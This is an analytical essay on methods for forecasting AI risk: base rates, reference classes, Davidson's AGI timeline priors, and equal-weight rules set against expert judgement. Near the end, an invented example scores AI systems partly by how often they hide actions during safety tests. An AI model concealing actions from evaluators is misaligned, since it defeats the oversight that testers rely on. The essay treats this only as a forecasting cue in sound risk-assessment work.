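Gelman (2026), in a blog post also called *The optimizer's curse*, stresses that the curse makes people too optimistic about the option they choose, though the choice itself may be sound. This is right if all the estimates are equally reliable and share a baseline, because shrinking them by the same fraction leaves their order unchanged. But the order can change when some estimates are much less reliable than others. The blogger titotal, in *The best cause will disappoint you* (2026), simulated a choice among thirty charitable projects whose true effects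 had a standard deviation of 100 lives saved per million dollars. Fifteen had solid evidence, with errors of 50 lives, and fifteen were speculative, with errors of 200. The project with the highest raw estimate was speculative 93% of the time, and choosing it was usually a mistake. The shrinkage formula gives the solid estimates a weight of 0.8 and the speculative ones 0.2. With those weights, the simulated donor chose a solid project 90% of the time and was right in 75% of cases.

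As titotal points out, gut feelings contain errors just as calculations do, so relying on them instead doesn't avoid the problem. Anyone who compares twenty possible AI disasters and devotes a career to the one that feels worst has probably picked one they overestimate.

People also choose forecasters this way, trusting whoever made one spectacular correct prediction. Denrell and Fang (2010), in *Predicting the Next Big Thing*, argue that correctly predicting an extreme event can be a sign of poor judgement, since people who make many extreme predictions will get some of them right. They tested this partly on professional forecasts in the Wall Street Journal. According to Harvard Business Review's *“Experts” Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky* (2013), the analyst who correctly called the most unusual movements in interest and inflation rates made forecasts that missed by 41.5% on average,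 against 17.4% for the others. Someone who foresaw the success of chatbots therefore deserves extra trust only if their other predictions were also good.

### Karnofsky's argument and claims without precedent

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, applied the same reasoning to donations in *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011). He was responding to donors who multiplied several rough guesses and took the product as a charity's expected value. Some argued that charities working to prevent human extinction must be best, because any imaginable chance of success would outweigh everything else.

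Karnofsky's simplest example comes from BeerAdvocate, a site that ranked beers as if each had ten extra reviews at the site's average of 3.66 stars. Three five-star reviews bring a beer to only 3.97, while a hundred bring it to 4.88. More reviews mean less error, so they increase the weight on the beer's own ratings, which corresponds to *T*/(*T* + *S*).

He then considered extravagant claims. Suppose that the value of one's actions has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and that someone claims an action is worth *X*. If the claim's error has a standard deviation of *X*, as large as the claim itself, the claim's weight is 1/(1 + *X*²) and the corrected value is *X*/(1 + *X*²). A claim of 10 is then worth about 0.1, and a claim of 100 about 0.01. Once *X* is above 1, the corrected value falls as the claim gets bigger. If donors instead just assume a 99.99% chance that the claim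 is worthless, their estimate is 0.0001 × *X*, which grows without limit as *X* increases.

Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, worked out the mathematics for the post. He commented under it that the adjustment was meant to show that explicit estimates mislead, and that it would be much harder to use in a precise calculation. One difficulty is choosing the baseline. David Barry, a reader, started from a published estimate of $100 per life saved and assumed that this would put a charity in the top 5%. The baseline came to $260 per life if cost-effectiveness varied tenfold across the middle 95% of charities, and $4,500 if it varied ten-thousandfold. Karnofsky thought his gut gave him a better baseline than a formal calculation would. His method therefore uses one unvalidated intuition to correct another, although experience of ordinary charities gives the correcting intuition some support.

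The philosopher Toby Ord agreed that estimates need adjusting but replied that the bell-shaped distributions in GiveWell's post do not fit the most extreme cases. A bell curve makes values far from the average almost impossible, so the formula will treat a true but unprecedented claim as an error. Suppose past values average 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and a new claim of 10 has a standard error of 2. The formula gives the claim a weight of 0.2 and a corrected value of 2. Now allow a 1% chance that the claim belongs to a different class of events, whose values have the same average but a standard deviation of 10. The corrected value rises to about 9.4, because a reading of 10 is so improbable in the ordinary class that the claim more likely belongs to the other one.

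If the claim's error is 10, as in Karnofsky's example, the same 1% raises the corrected value only from 0.10 to 0.14. Heavy shrinkage is therefore safe for claims that are little more than guesses, but it can discount a claim with decent evidence too heavily. People who disagree about AI risk often disagree about whether the arguments for it are little more than guesses or have decent evidence behind them.

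Kahneman and Tversky anticipated a similar complaint, that their procedure almost never predicts an exceptional outcome. They answered that a fallible forecaster can catch a few exceptional cases only by wrongly calling many others exceptional, which usually does more harm than good. This answer is persuasive for a publisher, who can miss one bestseller and publish others, but weaker for extinction, where a single miss could be final and false alarms may do little harm by comparison. That is a reason to take precautions even if the probability of extinction is low, but it does not raise the probability.

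The base rate may also be too low. In *Forecasting transformative AI*, Karnofsky (2021) argued that AI transforming the world within a few decades is a less extraordinary claim than it seems. The philosopher Richard Chappell gave one reason in a January 2026 discussion of *The basic argument for AI safety*. He thinks superintelligence is much more likely to arrive in a decade that has already seen surprising progress, and in which a fair number of experts take the possibility seriously, than in a decade without these signs. A base rate averaged over all decades would then be too low for the 2020s, and giving an intuition any weight below 1 would bring some of that error into the estimate.

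## Choosing what to compare AI with

A base rate depends on which past cases go into it, so anyone who wants one for AI must first decide what AI resembles. For many subjects the choice is easy. In 1976 Daniel Kahneman was on a team writing a course on judgement and decision making for Israeli high schools. He asked each member to write down how long a complete draft would take, and the answers ranged from 18 to 30 months. He then asked the team's curriculum expert how long similar teams had taken from the same stage. The expert recalled that about 40% had given up and the others had taken seven to ten years. Kahneman's team finished about eight years later.

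Kahneman and Lovallo (1993), in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*, distinguish two ways of making such a forecast. People who take the *inside view* work from the plan and circumstances of the project. People who take the *outside view* treat the project as one member of a class and look at how the others turned out. Kahneman and Lovallo argue that people strongly prefer the inside view, and treat problems as unique even when they could consult the statistics. The curriculum expert knew about the other teams but had still written down 30 months or less.

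### Where the outside view works

Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large construction projects, developed the outside view into a method called *reference class forecasting*. He and two colleagues had found average cost overruns of 45% for rail projects, 34% for bridges and tunnels, and 20% for roads, according to *The Oxford Olympics Study 2016* (2016). If planners keep making errors of similar size, later planners can correct for them. They collect completed projects of the same type, rank the overruns from smallest to largest, and use that ranking to decide how much to add to a new budget.

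*From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (2013) describes the first practical use, for Britain's Department for Transport. A rail planner who accepts a 50% risk of going over budget should add 40% to the estimate, and one who accepts only a 10% risk should add 68%. For a £4 billion project, that means adding £1.6 billion or £2.7 billion, according to *Survival of the Unfittest* (2013).

Reference class forecasting has a good record. Park (2021), in *Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment*, found that the average overrun in the UK fell from 38% to 5% after planners began to use it. Larger budgets reduce overruns even when construction costs stay the same, so this is evidence of better forecasts, not cheaper building. Other things may also have changed between the two periods. But *Practical application and empirical evaluation of reference class forecasting for project management*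 compared the method with standard techniques on data from real projects and found that it was best at forecasting both cost and time.

These successes depend on having many similar projects with recorded outcomes. Even for construction, *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013) says that choosing the reference class takes "both art and science". An AI catastrophe would be unprecedented, and the paper warns that the outside view may miss such outcomes.

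### What people compare AI with

Several comparisons come up repeatedly in arguments about AI, and they point in very different directions.

| Past cases | What they suggest about AI |
|---|---|
| Steam power, electricity, computers | Decades of disruption, which humanity survives |
| Predictions that a new world is about to begin | The prediction is wrong (0% success so far) |
| Centuries that humanity has survived | Extinction risk of about 0.03% per century |
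| Capable species meeting less capable ones | High risk for humans, but nobody has a rate |
| Earlier jumps in economic growth | World output doubles every few weeks |
| Recent improvement in AI systems | Human-level performance soon |

Some of the disagreement is only apparent, because the rows address different questions. Recent trends are relevant to when AI will match humans, but offer little evidence about whether humans will stay in control. Someone could accept them and also accept human survival as evidence about extinction, since it has no bearing on dates.

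The 0% comes from taw, a commenter on the forum LessWrong, who dismissed predictions of an AI-driven transformation because they belong with "beliefs in coming of a new world". Earlier predictions of imminent human-level AI have a similar record. Until a technology first arrives, every prediction that it would already exist is wrong, whether it is a year away or impossible. In 1902, this was true of every prediction that aeroplanes would exist by then. The failures count against the forecasters' judgement and are some evidence that the task is hard. Tom Davidson's work, described below, gives a numerical estimate of how strong that evidence is.

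The figure for human survival comes from a rule that the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised. If we start with no idea how likely an event is, and it does not happen in *n* trials, the chance that it happens in the next trial is 1/(*n* + 2). Our species has existed for roughly 300,000 years, or 3,000 centuries, which gives a 1/3,002 chance of extinction in the next century. The AI experts in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament gave a median of 3% for extinction from AI by 2100, about ninety times as high. None of the 3,000 centuries contained machines that could outthink people, so the record is better evidence about volcanoes and asteroids than about AI. The record also could not have included a human extinction, because nobody would have survived to count the centuries.

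Extrapolating from smaller disasters has similar problems, even with far more data. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal used a study of more than 13,000 terrorist attacks over fifty years, whose death tolls followed a regular statistical curve. Extending that curve to the whole world population gave a 3 in a billion chance that terrorism will cause human extinction in the next fifty years. titotal advises against taking this number seriously. The data cover about three orders of magnitude, and the extrapolation adds seven more. The curve's exponent also varied between 1.5 and 3, which changes the answer by a factor of about thirty billion over seven orders of magnitude. Extrapolating from deaths caused by AI so far would probably also give a tiny probability of extinction, but that estimate would be based on today's systems, not the ones people fear.

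No such calculation supports the comparison with other species. Humans have driven many animals to extinction, often without meaning to, while rats and dogs have prospered alongside us. Any extinction rate would depend on which encounters we counted. Humans also design and train AI systems, which no animal did with humans.

Economic growth offers more data but few cases. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, the economist Robin Hanson (1998) modelled world output since two million BC as three eras, each with its own steady growth rate. Output doubled about every 224,000 years under hunting, every 909 years under farming, and every 6.3 years under industry once that era is fully established. Hanson also added an earlier era in which animal brains doubled in size every 34 million years. Each later era grew about 140 to 250 times as fast as the one before. If another era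 follows with a jump of that size, output will double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks.

Hanson also fitted a simpler model to the same history. Its total squared error was only about 9% larger, but it put the next doubling time anywhere between 0.05 and 4 years. Four years is about 160 times as long as 1.3 weeks, so the choice of model, which the data barely support, can determine whether the forecast is astonishing or merely impressive. Hanson conceded in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity* that identifying the earliest eras is very speculative.

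Forecasters also have to choose how far back to look. Economic growth has been roughly constant since 1900, and growth of 30% a year would be far outside anything on record. But a report by Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, argues that 120 steady years are not enough to rule out another acceleration, because growth sped up greatly over the longer run. Forecasters who start in 1900 and those who start in 10,000 BC are both taking an outside view.

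### A base rate from years without success

In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021), Tom Davidson built a base rate from the history of AI research to estimate when someone will build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. He imagined a person who went into isolation in 1956, when the field began, and has since learned only how much effort went into AI each year and that nobody has built AGI yet.

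After 64 failed years, to the end of 2020, Laplace's rule gives a 1/66 chance of building AGI in the next year and about a 20% chance by the end of 2036. Davidson rejects this because the rule also implies that researchers in 1956 had a 50% chance of building AGI in their first year and a 91% chance within ten, and ambitious research programmes almost never succeed that fast. The result also depends on the unit of time, since counting in months raises the ten-year figure to 99%.

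His more general rule replaces the 50% with a chosen *first-trial probability*, 1/*N*. After *n* failures,

chance of success in the next trial = 1/(*N* + *n*/*v*)

The larger *v* is, the more slowly failures reduce the estimate. Laplace's rule is the case where *N* is 2 and *v* is 1. Davidson also sets *v* to 1 but prefers an *N* of about 300, so after 64 failures the annual chance of success is 1/364. The chance of failing again is 363/364 in the next year, 364/365 in the year after, and so on up to 378/379 in the sixteenth. When we multiply these, everything cancels except 363/379, or 95.8%, so the probability of AGI by 2036 is 4.2%.

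Sixty-four years without success lowered the estimated annual chance of AGI only from 1/300 to 1/364, because anyone who started at 1/300 never expected quick success. A person who thinks AGI is very unlikely in the near future must therefore have thought so from the start, for reasons other than the failures.

Most of the effort goes into choosing *N*, which Davidson did using further reference classes. The table shows the figures he drew from three of them and the probability of AGI by 2036 that the rule then gives.

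| Reference class | First-trial probability | AGI by 2036 |
|---|---|---|
| Technologies that a serious research field is trying to build, lower bound | 1/3000 | 0.5% |
| The same, cautious estimate | 1/300 | 4.2% |
| The same, optimistic estimate | 1/50 | 12% |
| Technologies that transform work and society | below 1/130 | below 8% |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | 1/170 | 6.4% |

Davidson considers the research fields the most informative class, but his eleven examples all succeeded, in a median of 75 years. He tried to allow for the missing failures in the cautious estimate. The conjectures have the best data, but he considers them the least relevant. He calls all the arguments fairly weak and thinks a reasonable person could differ from his numbers by a factor of three or more.

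The estimate also depends on the unit of effort. The central estimate for 2036 rises to 8% if a trial is a fixed percentage increase in total researcher-years, and to 15% if it is an increase in the computing power behind the largest AI systems. Both were growing fast, so Davidson expected many more trials in the same sixteen years. He combined the versions using weights he set by intuition, allowed for the possibility that AGI is impossible, and reached about 8%, with a plausible range from 1% to 18%.

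The rule excludes any evidence about how close researchers are to AGI. In 2021 Davidson thought this made his near-term probabilities too high, because the best systems were then far from AGI. Today it probably makes them too low. If AGI still does not exist at the end of 2026, repeating the calculation with 70 failures and ten years left lowers the probability of AGI by 2036 from 4.2% to 2.6%. This version of the rule counts those six years only as six more failures, even though AI systems improved enormously during them. Davidson intended the result as a starting point to be adjusted using other evidence, and a person who stops there ignores most of what is known about AI.

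### Reference class tennis

Hanson has argued about the choice of class for two decades with Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and prominent writer on the dangers of AI. In a 2005 email exchange, Yudkowsky wrote that no past situation was similar enough to give an outside view of when AI will arrive. Hanson (2005), in *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, suggested using events that forecasters had described as unprecedented. Someone could collect these predictions and count how many came true. Yudkowsky answered that Hanson already had a good idea of what this class would show when he proposed it, and that a class somebody has to invent is not an outside view. Hanson replied that the inside view is so often bad that even a crude outside view is usually a big improvement.

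Three years later, in *Outside View of Singularity*, Hanson used his growth eras to argue that no AI in a basement would take over the world. Early adopters' advantage over everyone else had shrunk with each new era. Britain, for example, began the industrial revolution but gained little relative to the rest of Western Europe. A reader objected that farming and industry were hard to keep secret, whereas a company can keep its AI's code on its own servers. This is a good objection because the trend Hanson extended depended on how easily neighbours could copy an innovation.

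Yudkowsky coined the phrase "reference class tennis" for such exchanges in *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter*. If he had to choose a reference class, he would group self-improving AI with the origin of life and the appearance of human designers, and conclude that anyone who expects things to go on roughly as before will look far too conservative. He prefers not to choose one because, whatever happens, people will be able to say afterwards that AI resembled whichever class fits the outcome. He would rather reason about causes and accept vague predictions.

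He illustrates the proper use of the outside view with students who plan to finish their homework ten days early and repeatedly finish one day early. The past cases are as similar to the new one as they are to each other, so a forecaster is "drawing another ball" from the same barrel. British railways meet this useful test, but AI, agriculture and the origin of life do not, because they differ from one another in almost every respect.

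Hanson replied in the comments that he had offered many other arguments and had never tried to end the discussion. He sees a continuum between inside and outside views, where the important question is how well grounded the concepts are, and he asked what track record other people had when they reasoned with concepts such as "intelligence" and "self-improving". This weakens Yudkowsky's alternative, because causal reasoning about self-improving AI has no more of a track record than reasoning from the growth eras does. But the strongest evidence for Hanson's claim that a crude outside view usually helps comes from tasks that people repeat, such as railways and homework, and nobody has shown that this benefit extends to a class with four members.

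### Whether extinction has a reference class

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that human extinction from AI has no usable reference class. They treat usefulness as a matter of degree. Past tosses of a coin are an excellent guide to the next one. Insurers' estimates of the risk of a car accident might vary by 20% depending on which drivers they compare, which is good enough for insurance. Political events are harder to estimate this way, and extinction from AI is far harder still. People have proposed animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents as reference classes, but Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these helps predict whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

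No human has seen an asteroid impact that could threaten our survival, but we can estimate the risk of one because astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts, and physics relates an asteroid's size to its frequency and effects. We have no comparable way to use chatbots' mistakes to estimate the risk that AI will end humanity.

Philip Tetlock, who helped to organise the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, is more optimistic about forecasting events that look unique. Narayanan and Kapoor quote his example of Greece leaving the eurozone, which no country had done by 2015. A forecaster could treat it as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement, or a forced change of currency. Tetlock defends the same approach for the collapse of the Soviet Union. He is right that a reference class is always available, but this doesn't answer Narayanan and Kapoor, who accept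 that point and deny that the comparison is very informative about AI. The main question is whether any set of past cases shares enough of the causes of an AI catastrophe for its frequency to change a careful person's estimate.

The answer may differ between whether AGI will arrive and whether people will keep control of it. Researchers in a field have often built what they set out to build, which gives some guidance about whether AGI will arrive. But no past case shows how often people keep control of something more capable than themselves. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is much stronger on this second question, which even Davidson's elaborate method does not address.

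Probabilities can be useful even if extinction has no reference class. "Very unlikely" may mean one in twenty to one reader and one in a million to another, so a government that hears the phrase won't know whether to act. A forecaster who moves from 1% to 3% after a new discovery also shows how important the discovery seems, while calling the risk "low" both times would hide the change. And people who reject numbers still have to decide whether the risk justifies a precaution, which requires some estimate, even an unstated one. These are good reasons to state beliefs as probabilities, but doing so does not make the beliefs more accurate. Nor does it by itself meet Narayanan and Kapoor's demand that a government be able to justify to the public the estimates behind burdensome restrictions.

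### Naming the classes and weighting them

The phrase "outside view" can hide these difficulties. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster, complained in *Taboo "Outside View"* that people now apply it to extrapolating trends, deferring to experts, correcting for a community's bias, and rejecting an idea because it sounds like science fiction. He guessed from conversations, without counting, that only about 20% of uses involve a reference class, but his complaint does not depend on the exact share. The evidence from railway budgets supports using reference classes, but not distrusting strange ideas. Kokotajlo recommends naming the method instead, and using the word "analogy" when there are few cases or the similarities are weak. By that standard, the comparisons with other species and with the origin of life are analogies.

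A forecaster who still wants a base rate for AI should first decide what to predict, because a reference class that helps predict the date of AGI may be useless for predicting extinction. The forecaster should then list several classes, including one an opponent would choose, before working out what each implies. This guards against choosing a class after knowing the answer, which Yudkowsky worries people do. The forecaster can then follow Davidson in taking an estimate from each class and weighting it by relevance.

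Suppose a forecaster uses three of Davidson's figures for AGI by 2036, giving 60% of the weight to the cautious 4.2%, 30% to the optimistic 12% and 10% to the 6.4% from mathematics. The result is about 7%. A critic who swaps the two largest weights gets about 9%. If the critic instead gives a fifth of the total weight to an extrapolation of recent AI progress that implies 60%, the result rises to about 17%. In this example, adding a reference class changes the result much more than reweighting the original three.

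No formula determines what belongs on the list. Narayanan and Kapoor say that choosing a reference class comes down to the analyst's intuition, and Davidson describes his own choices as highly subjective. As with Karnofsky's baseline for charities, the analyst is still using one intuition to correct another, but other people can at least see the list and the weights and argue about them.

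## Combining experts' cues with a simple rule instead of overall judgement

The methods described so far adjust an expert's overall verdict. Experts can instead supply only the *cues*, the separate pieces of information that bear on a question, which are then combined by a fixed rule.

*The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) describes such a rule, which the sociologist Ernest Burgess built in the 1920s to predict which prisoners in Illinois would commit further crimes if released on parole. Burgess listed 21 factors, including age, type of offence and whether the man had held a job, scored each as 0 or 1, and added up the scores. One of the 68 men with at least 16 favourable factors committed another crime, compared with 19 of the 25 men with fewer than five.

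Burgess also compared a cut-off of ten factors with the opinions of two prison psychiatrists. The psychiatrists were right 85% and 80% of the time when they expected a man to keep to his parole, and 30% and 51% of the time when they expected a violation. The rule was right 86% of the time when it predicted that a man would keep to his parole and 51% of the time when it predicted a violation. It also covered every man, whereas the psychiatrists had marked some as uncertain.

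### Expert judgement against fixed rules

The psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed comparisons of this kind in a 1954 book. In *clinical prediction*, a person combines the information in their head, perhaps after discussing the case with colleagues. In *statistical prediction*, a fixed procedure combines it, so the same information always gives the same answer. The two methods differ only in how they combine information, so a rule can use a doctor's impression of a patient if the doctor records it in a form the rule can process.

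Meehl found about 20 studies, on outcomes ranging from academic success to violence. According to Kahneman and Klein, statistical predictions were more accurate in almost every case, although the rules used only part of the information that the clinicians had. In 2000, William Grove and colleagues published a review of 136 studies. By Recht's account, the rule was more accurate by at least about five percentage points in 46% of them, the two methods were about equal in 48%, and judgement was clearly more accurate in fewer than 6%. In a 2006 review of 48 predictions, 52% favoured statistical methods and 10% favoured judgement. In many fields, then, using a rule makes little difference to accuracy, but a rule rarely does worse than judgement and usually costs less than an expert's time.

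Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues (2013), in *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions*, measured the difference for employers and universities. They collected 25 samples from 17 studies in which experts and a rule predicted the same outcome from closely matched information. The table shows the average correlation between predictions and outcomes.

| Outcome | Fixed rule | Expert judgement |
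|---|---|---|
| Job performance | 0.44 | 0.28 |
| Advancement at work | 0.42 | 0.36 |
| Performance in training | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| University grades | 0.58 | 0.48 |
| Other academic achievement | 0.47 | 0.46 |

Overall judgement outperformed the rule in only one of the 25 samples, a group of 38 students. The experts knew the jobs and organisations involved, and often had more information about the applicants than the rule used.

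Most of these rules had weights fitted to past outcomes, so they perform better on that data than they will on new cases. When Kuncel and colleagues applied their strictest correction for this, the rules lost their advantage on two of the five outcomes, but judgement did not outperform them. Rules with equal weights need no such correction because their weights are not fitted to data. Eight of the 25 comparisons used equal weights, and the rule did better than judgement in all eight, with correlations such as 0.35 against 0.26.

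### Why a model of an expert can beat the expert

Fitting weights requires a record of outcomes, which does not exist for AI catastrophes. Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, proposed a method for situations like this and tested it on a problem where the outcomes were known. Twenty-nine clinical psychologists had rated how likely each of 861 psychiatric patients was to be psychotic rather than neurotic, based on 11 scores from a personality test. For each psychologist, Goldberg calculated the weighted sum of the scores that best reproduced that psychologist's ratings, without using the patients' actual diagnoses. He then checked whether the formula or the psychologist agreed better with the diagnoses.

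Of the 29 formulas, 25 did better than the psychologists they imitated. The average correlation with the diagnoses was 0.31 for the formulas and 0.28 for the psychologists. When Goldberg built the formulas from about 86 patients and tested them on the rest, they still beat 72% of the psychologists, so their advantage was not just a result of testing them on the same patients used to build them.

A formula derived entirely from someone's judgements can outperform that person because people are inconsistent. A tired or distracted psychologist may rate the same test result differently from one day to the next, and the formula averages out these fluctuations. Kahneman and Klein consider inconsistency the only plausible explanation, and cite a large 2008 meta-analysis by Karelaia and Hogarth that supports it.

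The psychologists' departures from their formulas did contain some real insight. Goldberg's figures imply that inconsistency lowered a typical psychologist's correlation by about 0.07 and insight raised it by about 0.05, so the formula still predicted better.

Averaging many people's judgements also removes noise. The average rating of all 29 psychologists had a correlation of 0.35, better than the typical formula, and modelling that average did not improve it further. If enough experts have time to judge every case, it may be better to average their judgements than to model one of them. But neither method corrects a mistake that all the experts share. If they all misunderstand what one of the test scores means, a formula based on their judgements will contain the same error.

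### Equal weights and random weights

The psychologist Robyn Dawes asked whether the experts' weights mattered at all. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) defines an *improper linear model* as a weighted sum of cues whose weights are not optimally fitted to outcomes. For example, the weights may be equal or chosen at random.

His best-known example predicts whether couples are happy by subtracting how often they argue from how often they have sex. Of 30 happily married couples, 28 had sex at least as often as they argued, while all 12 unhappy couples argued more often than they had sex. In a later group of 27 people, the difference had a correlation of 0.40 with ratings of happiness. Another study found a correlation of 0.81, but people in that study may have rated their happiness after keeping count, which may have influenced their ratings. Harford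 (2026), in *The surprising power of simple predictions*, recommends asking couples about their happiness first, because one woman decided to file for divorce after counting the sex and the fights.

Dawes and his colleague Bernard Corrigan made the same kind of comparison on five larger data sets. For each one, they fixed the sign of every cue in advance, so that a higher value predicted a higher outcome, and then chose the sizes of the weights at random. They repeated this 10,000 times. The table shows the average correlations with the outcome.

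| What people predicted | Judges | Models of the judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Fitted weights, new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis (Goldberg's data) | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Graduate students' grades, judged in Illinois | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| The same grades, judged in Oregon | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Faculty ratings of graduate students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
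| Value of ellipses in an experiment | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 | – |

The random weights did about as well as the models of the judges, or better, and equal weights beat both the judges and their models in every row. It was therefore enough to know which cues to use and whether each one should raise or lower the prediction. Goldberg's formulas did not need to capture any special skill in weighing the scores. Some of these figures are shaky, and the 0.19 for the judges of graduate students comes from only 23 students, but the pattern does not depend on that row.

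Adding cues together can work well even when causes interact, despite the common objection that it can't. The experimenters calculated each ellipse's value by multiplying its size, shape and greyness in pairs and adding the three products, yet a plain sum of the three features had a correlation of 0.97 with the true value. Adding works well here because each feature always pushes the value in the same direction. It would fail if a feature raised the outcome in some cases and lowered it in others.

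### Why the exact weights matter so little

Suppose two forecasters use the same two uncorrelated cues, X and Y, measured on the same scale. One counts Y double and uses X + 2Y, while the other counts X double and uses 2X + Y. They disagree by a factor of four about the relative importance of the cues, but their totals still correlate at 0.80. If X and Y correlate at 0.5, the totals correlate at 0.93, because a case that scores high on one cue tends to score high on the other. Dawes calls this a "flat maximum", meaning that weights near the best ones give nearly the same results.

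This no longer holds when cues are negatively correlated. If X and Y have a correlation of −0.5, the two totals correlate at only 0.5, so the colleagues will often rank cases differently.

Fitted weights also pick up chance patterns in the data, and they pick up more of them when there are fewer cases per cue. Dawes estimates that fitted weights need 15 to 20 cases per cue before they beat equal weights on new cases. The results in the table are consistent with this. Fitted weights did much better in Goldberg's data, which had 78 patients per score, while equal weights did better in the study of grades, which had only nine students per measure. By that estimate, a rule about AI catastrophes with five cues would need 75 to 100 past cases, including some actual catastrophes, before fitting was worthwhile.

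A short formula gives the accuracy of an equal-weight rule. If there are *M* cues, whose correlations average *c* with the outcome and *r* with one another, then

correlation of the total with the outcome = *M* × *c* / √(*M* + *M* × (*M* − 1) × *r*)

With three cues, *c* = 0.3 and *r* = 0.2, this gives a correlation of 0.44, so three weak cues together predict much better than any one of them alone. If the cues nearly duplicate each other, with *r* = 0.8, the correlation is only 0.32. Getting the direction of a cue wrong does far more damage than choosing poor weights. With *r* = 0.2, reversing one of the three cues lowers the correlation from 0.44 to 0.19, which is worse than using a single correct cue.

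### Building a rule for a question about AI

Experts seem to be most useful for finding and describing cues. In a study that Dawes cites, doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, recorded features of each, and then rated how severe each case was overall. Their ratings were unrelated to how long the patients survived, but a statistical model that combined the features they had recorded did predict survival.

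Denver's city government used this division of labour in the 1970s, when the police wanted a new bullet and civil liberties groups objected. The policymakers named three things that mattered: stopping an attacker from firing back, serious injury to the person shot, and harm to bystanders. Ballistics experts rated the available bullets on each. The policymakers could not agree on weights, so two psychologists, Kenneth Hammond and Leonard Adelman, suggested equal ones. This led to a bullet that was both more effective and less likely to injure than the standard one, and all sides accepted it. The choice of equal weights may have mattered little, because Dawes notes that any weights would have selected one of the eight bullets that no other bullet beat on both effectiveness and harm. Much of the benefit probably came from having the policymakers decide what mattered and the experts rate the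 bullets.

A rule about AI could follow the same steps. In this invented example, an agency has to decide which of three AI systems outside testers should examine first.

1. Ask several experts what they would look at, without asking how worried they are. Suppose they name how many hours of work a system can complete unaided, how often it hides an action in safety tests, and what share of its actions a person approves in advance.
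2. Fix the direction of each cue before looking at the data. Longer tasks and more hidden actions raise concern, and more human approval lowers it.
3. Standardise each cue by subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation. Without this step, approval would swamp hidden actions, because one ranges over 60 percentage points and the other over four.
4. Reverse the sign of any cue that lowers concern.
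5. Add the results with equal weights and compare the totals.

The table gives the invented figures, with the standardised scores in brackets.

| Cue | System A | System B | System C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours of work completed unaided | 30 (+1) | 20 (0) | 10 (−1) |
| Tests in which it hid an action | 2% (−1) | 6% (+1) | 4% (0) |
| Actions a person approves first | 50% (0) | 20% (+1) | 80% (−1) |
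| Total concern | 0 | +2 | −2 |

System B should go first. Someone impressed by System A's ability to work for 30 hours might have chosen A, but A ranks first only if task length counts more than three times as much as each of the other cues. People who disagree about whether to give task length one and a half times or twice the weight would still put B first.

A disagreement about a cue's direction would change the result. Suppose developers require human approval mainly for systems that have already alarmed them. Frequent approval would then be a sign of danger, so the third row would change sign. All three systems would score zero, and we could no longer use the rule to choose which to test first. The experts would probably all get the direction wrong in the same way, so asking more of them would not reveal the mistake.

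If experts are reluctant to accept equal weights, the agency could use Goldberg's method instead. An expert would rate several dozen descriptions of real or imaginary systems, and a formula fitted to those ratings would score new systems. This would remove the expert's inconsistency from one system to the next, but not an error that affected every rating alike, such as one caused by the wording of the question.

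### What carries over to AI

A rule like this needs no outcome data to set its weights, so it can be used where few other methods can. However, the evidence that such rules work comes from fields where researchers later saw who broke parole, who fell ill and who did well at university. Over the years, people in those fields also learned from such outcomes whether each cue made a result more or less likely. Admissions staff, for example, know that students with good grades tend to keep getting them. Nobody has that kind of experience with AI catastrophes, so a judgement about whether a cue raises or lowers the risk is itself an unvalidated intuition, though it is narrower and easier to argue about than an overall feeling of alarm.

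Dawes anticipated the objection that his studies covered only short-term outcomes such as grades. He replied that distant outcomes are harder for everyone to predict, and that no one had given a reason why rules should lose more accuracy than people do. This is a fair answer to someone who wants to return to judgement, but it doesn't show that rules can predict distant outcomes, since rules and experts could both be useless there.

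Recht has a more theoretical explanation of why rules beat judgement. Meehl's contests involved a short list of possible outcomes, information that a machine could process, and scoring by average accuracy. If the future resembles the past, the best strategy under that scoring is almost by definition a rule that did well on past cases. This explains the success of fitted rules better than that of equal weights, which no one chose for their past performance. Recht's argument could justify using a rule at an agency that ranks hundreds of AI systems each year and cares about its average accuracy, but not for a forecast of whether AI will end humanity, which concerns one case with no similar past to learn from.

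The rule also gives no probability. The scores in the table only compare the three systems with each other, so even if all three were harmless, one would still get the top score. To turn a score of +2 into a probability, the agency would need to know how often systems with that score had caused harm. Multiplying the probabilities of successive steps toward a catastrophe does give a probability, but someone has to estimate the probability of each step.

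Even a good rule may predict poorly. Dawes reported that a formula with fitted weights correlated at about 0.4 with later faculty ratings, compared with 0.2 for an admissions committee. A dean objected that "Twice nothing is nothing". Dawes answered that explaining 16% of the variation is better than explaining 4%, and that there was no reason to think anyone could predict the rest. For AI, such rules are probably most useful for questions that resolve soon and often, such as which newly released systems will cause security incidents within a year, because the agency could then check its signs against outcomes and correct them.

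### When to overrule the rule

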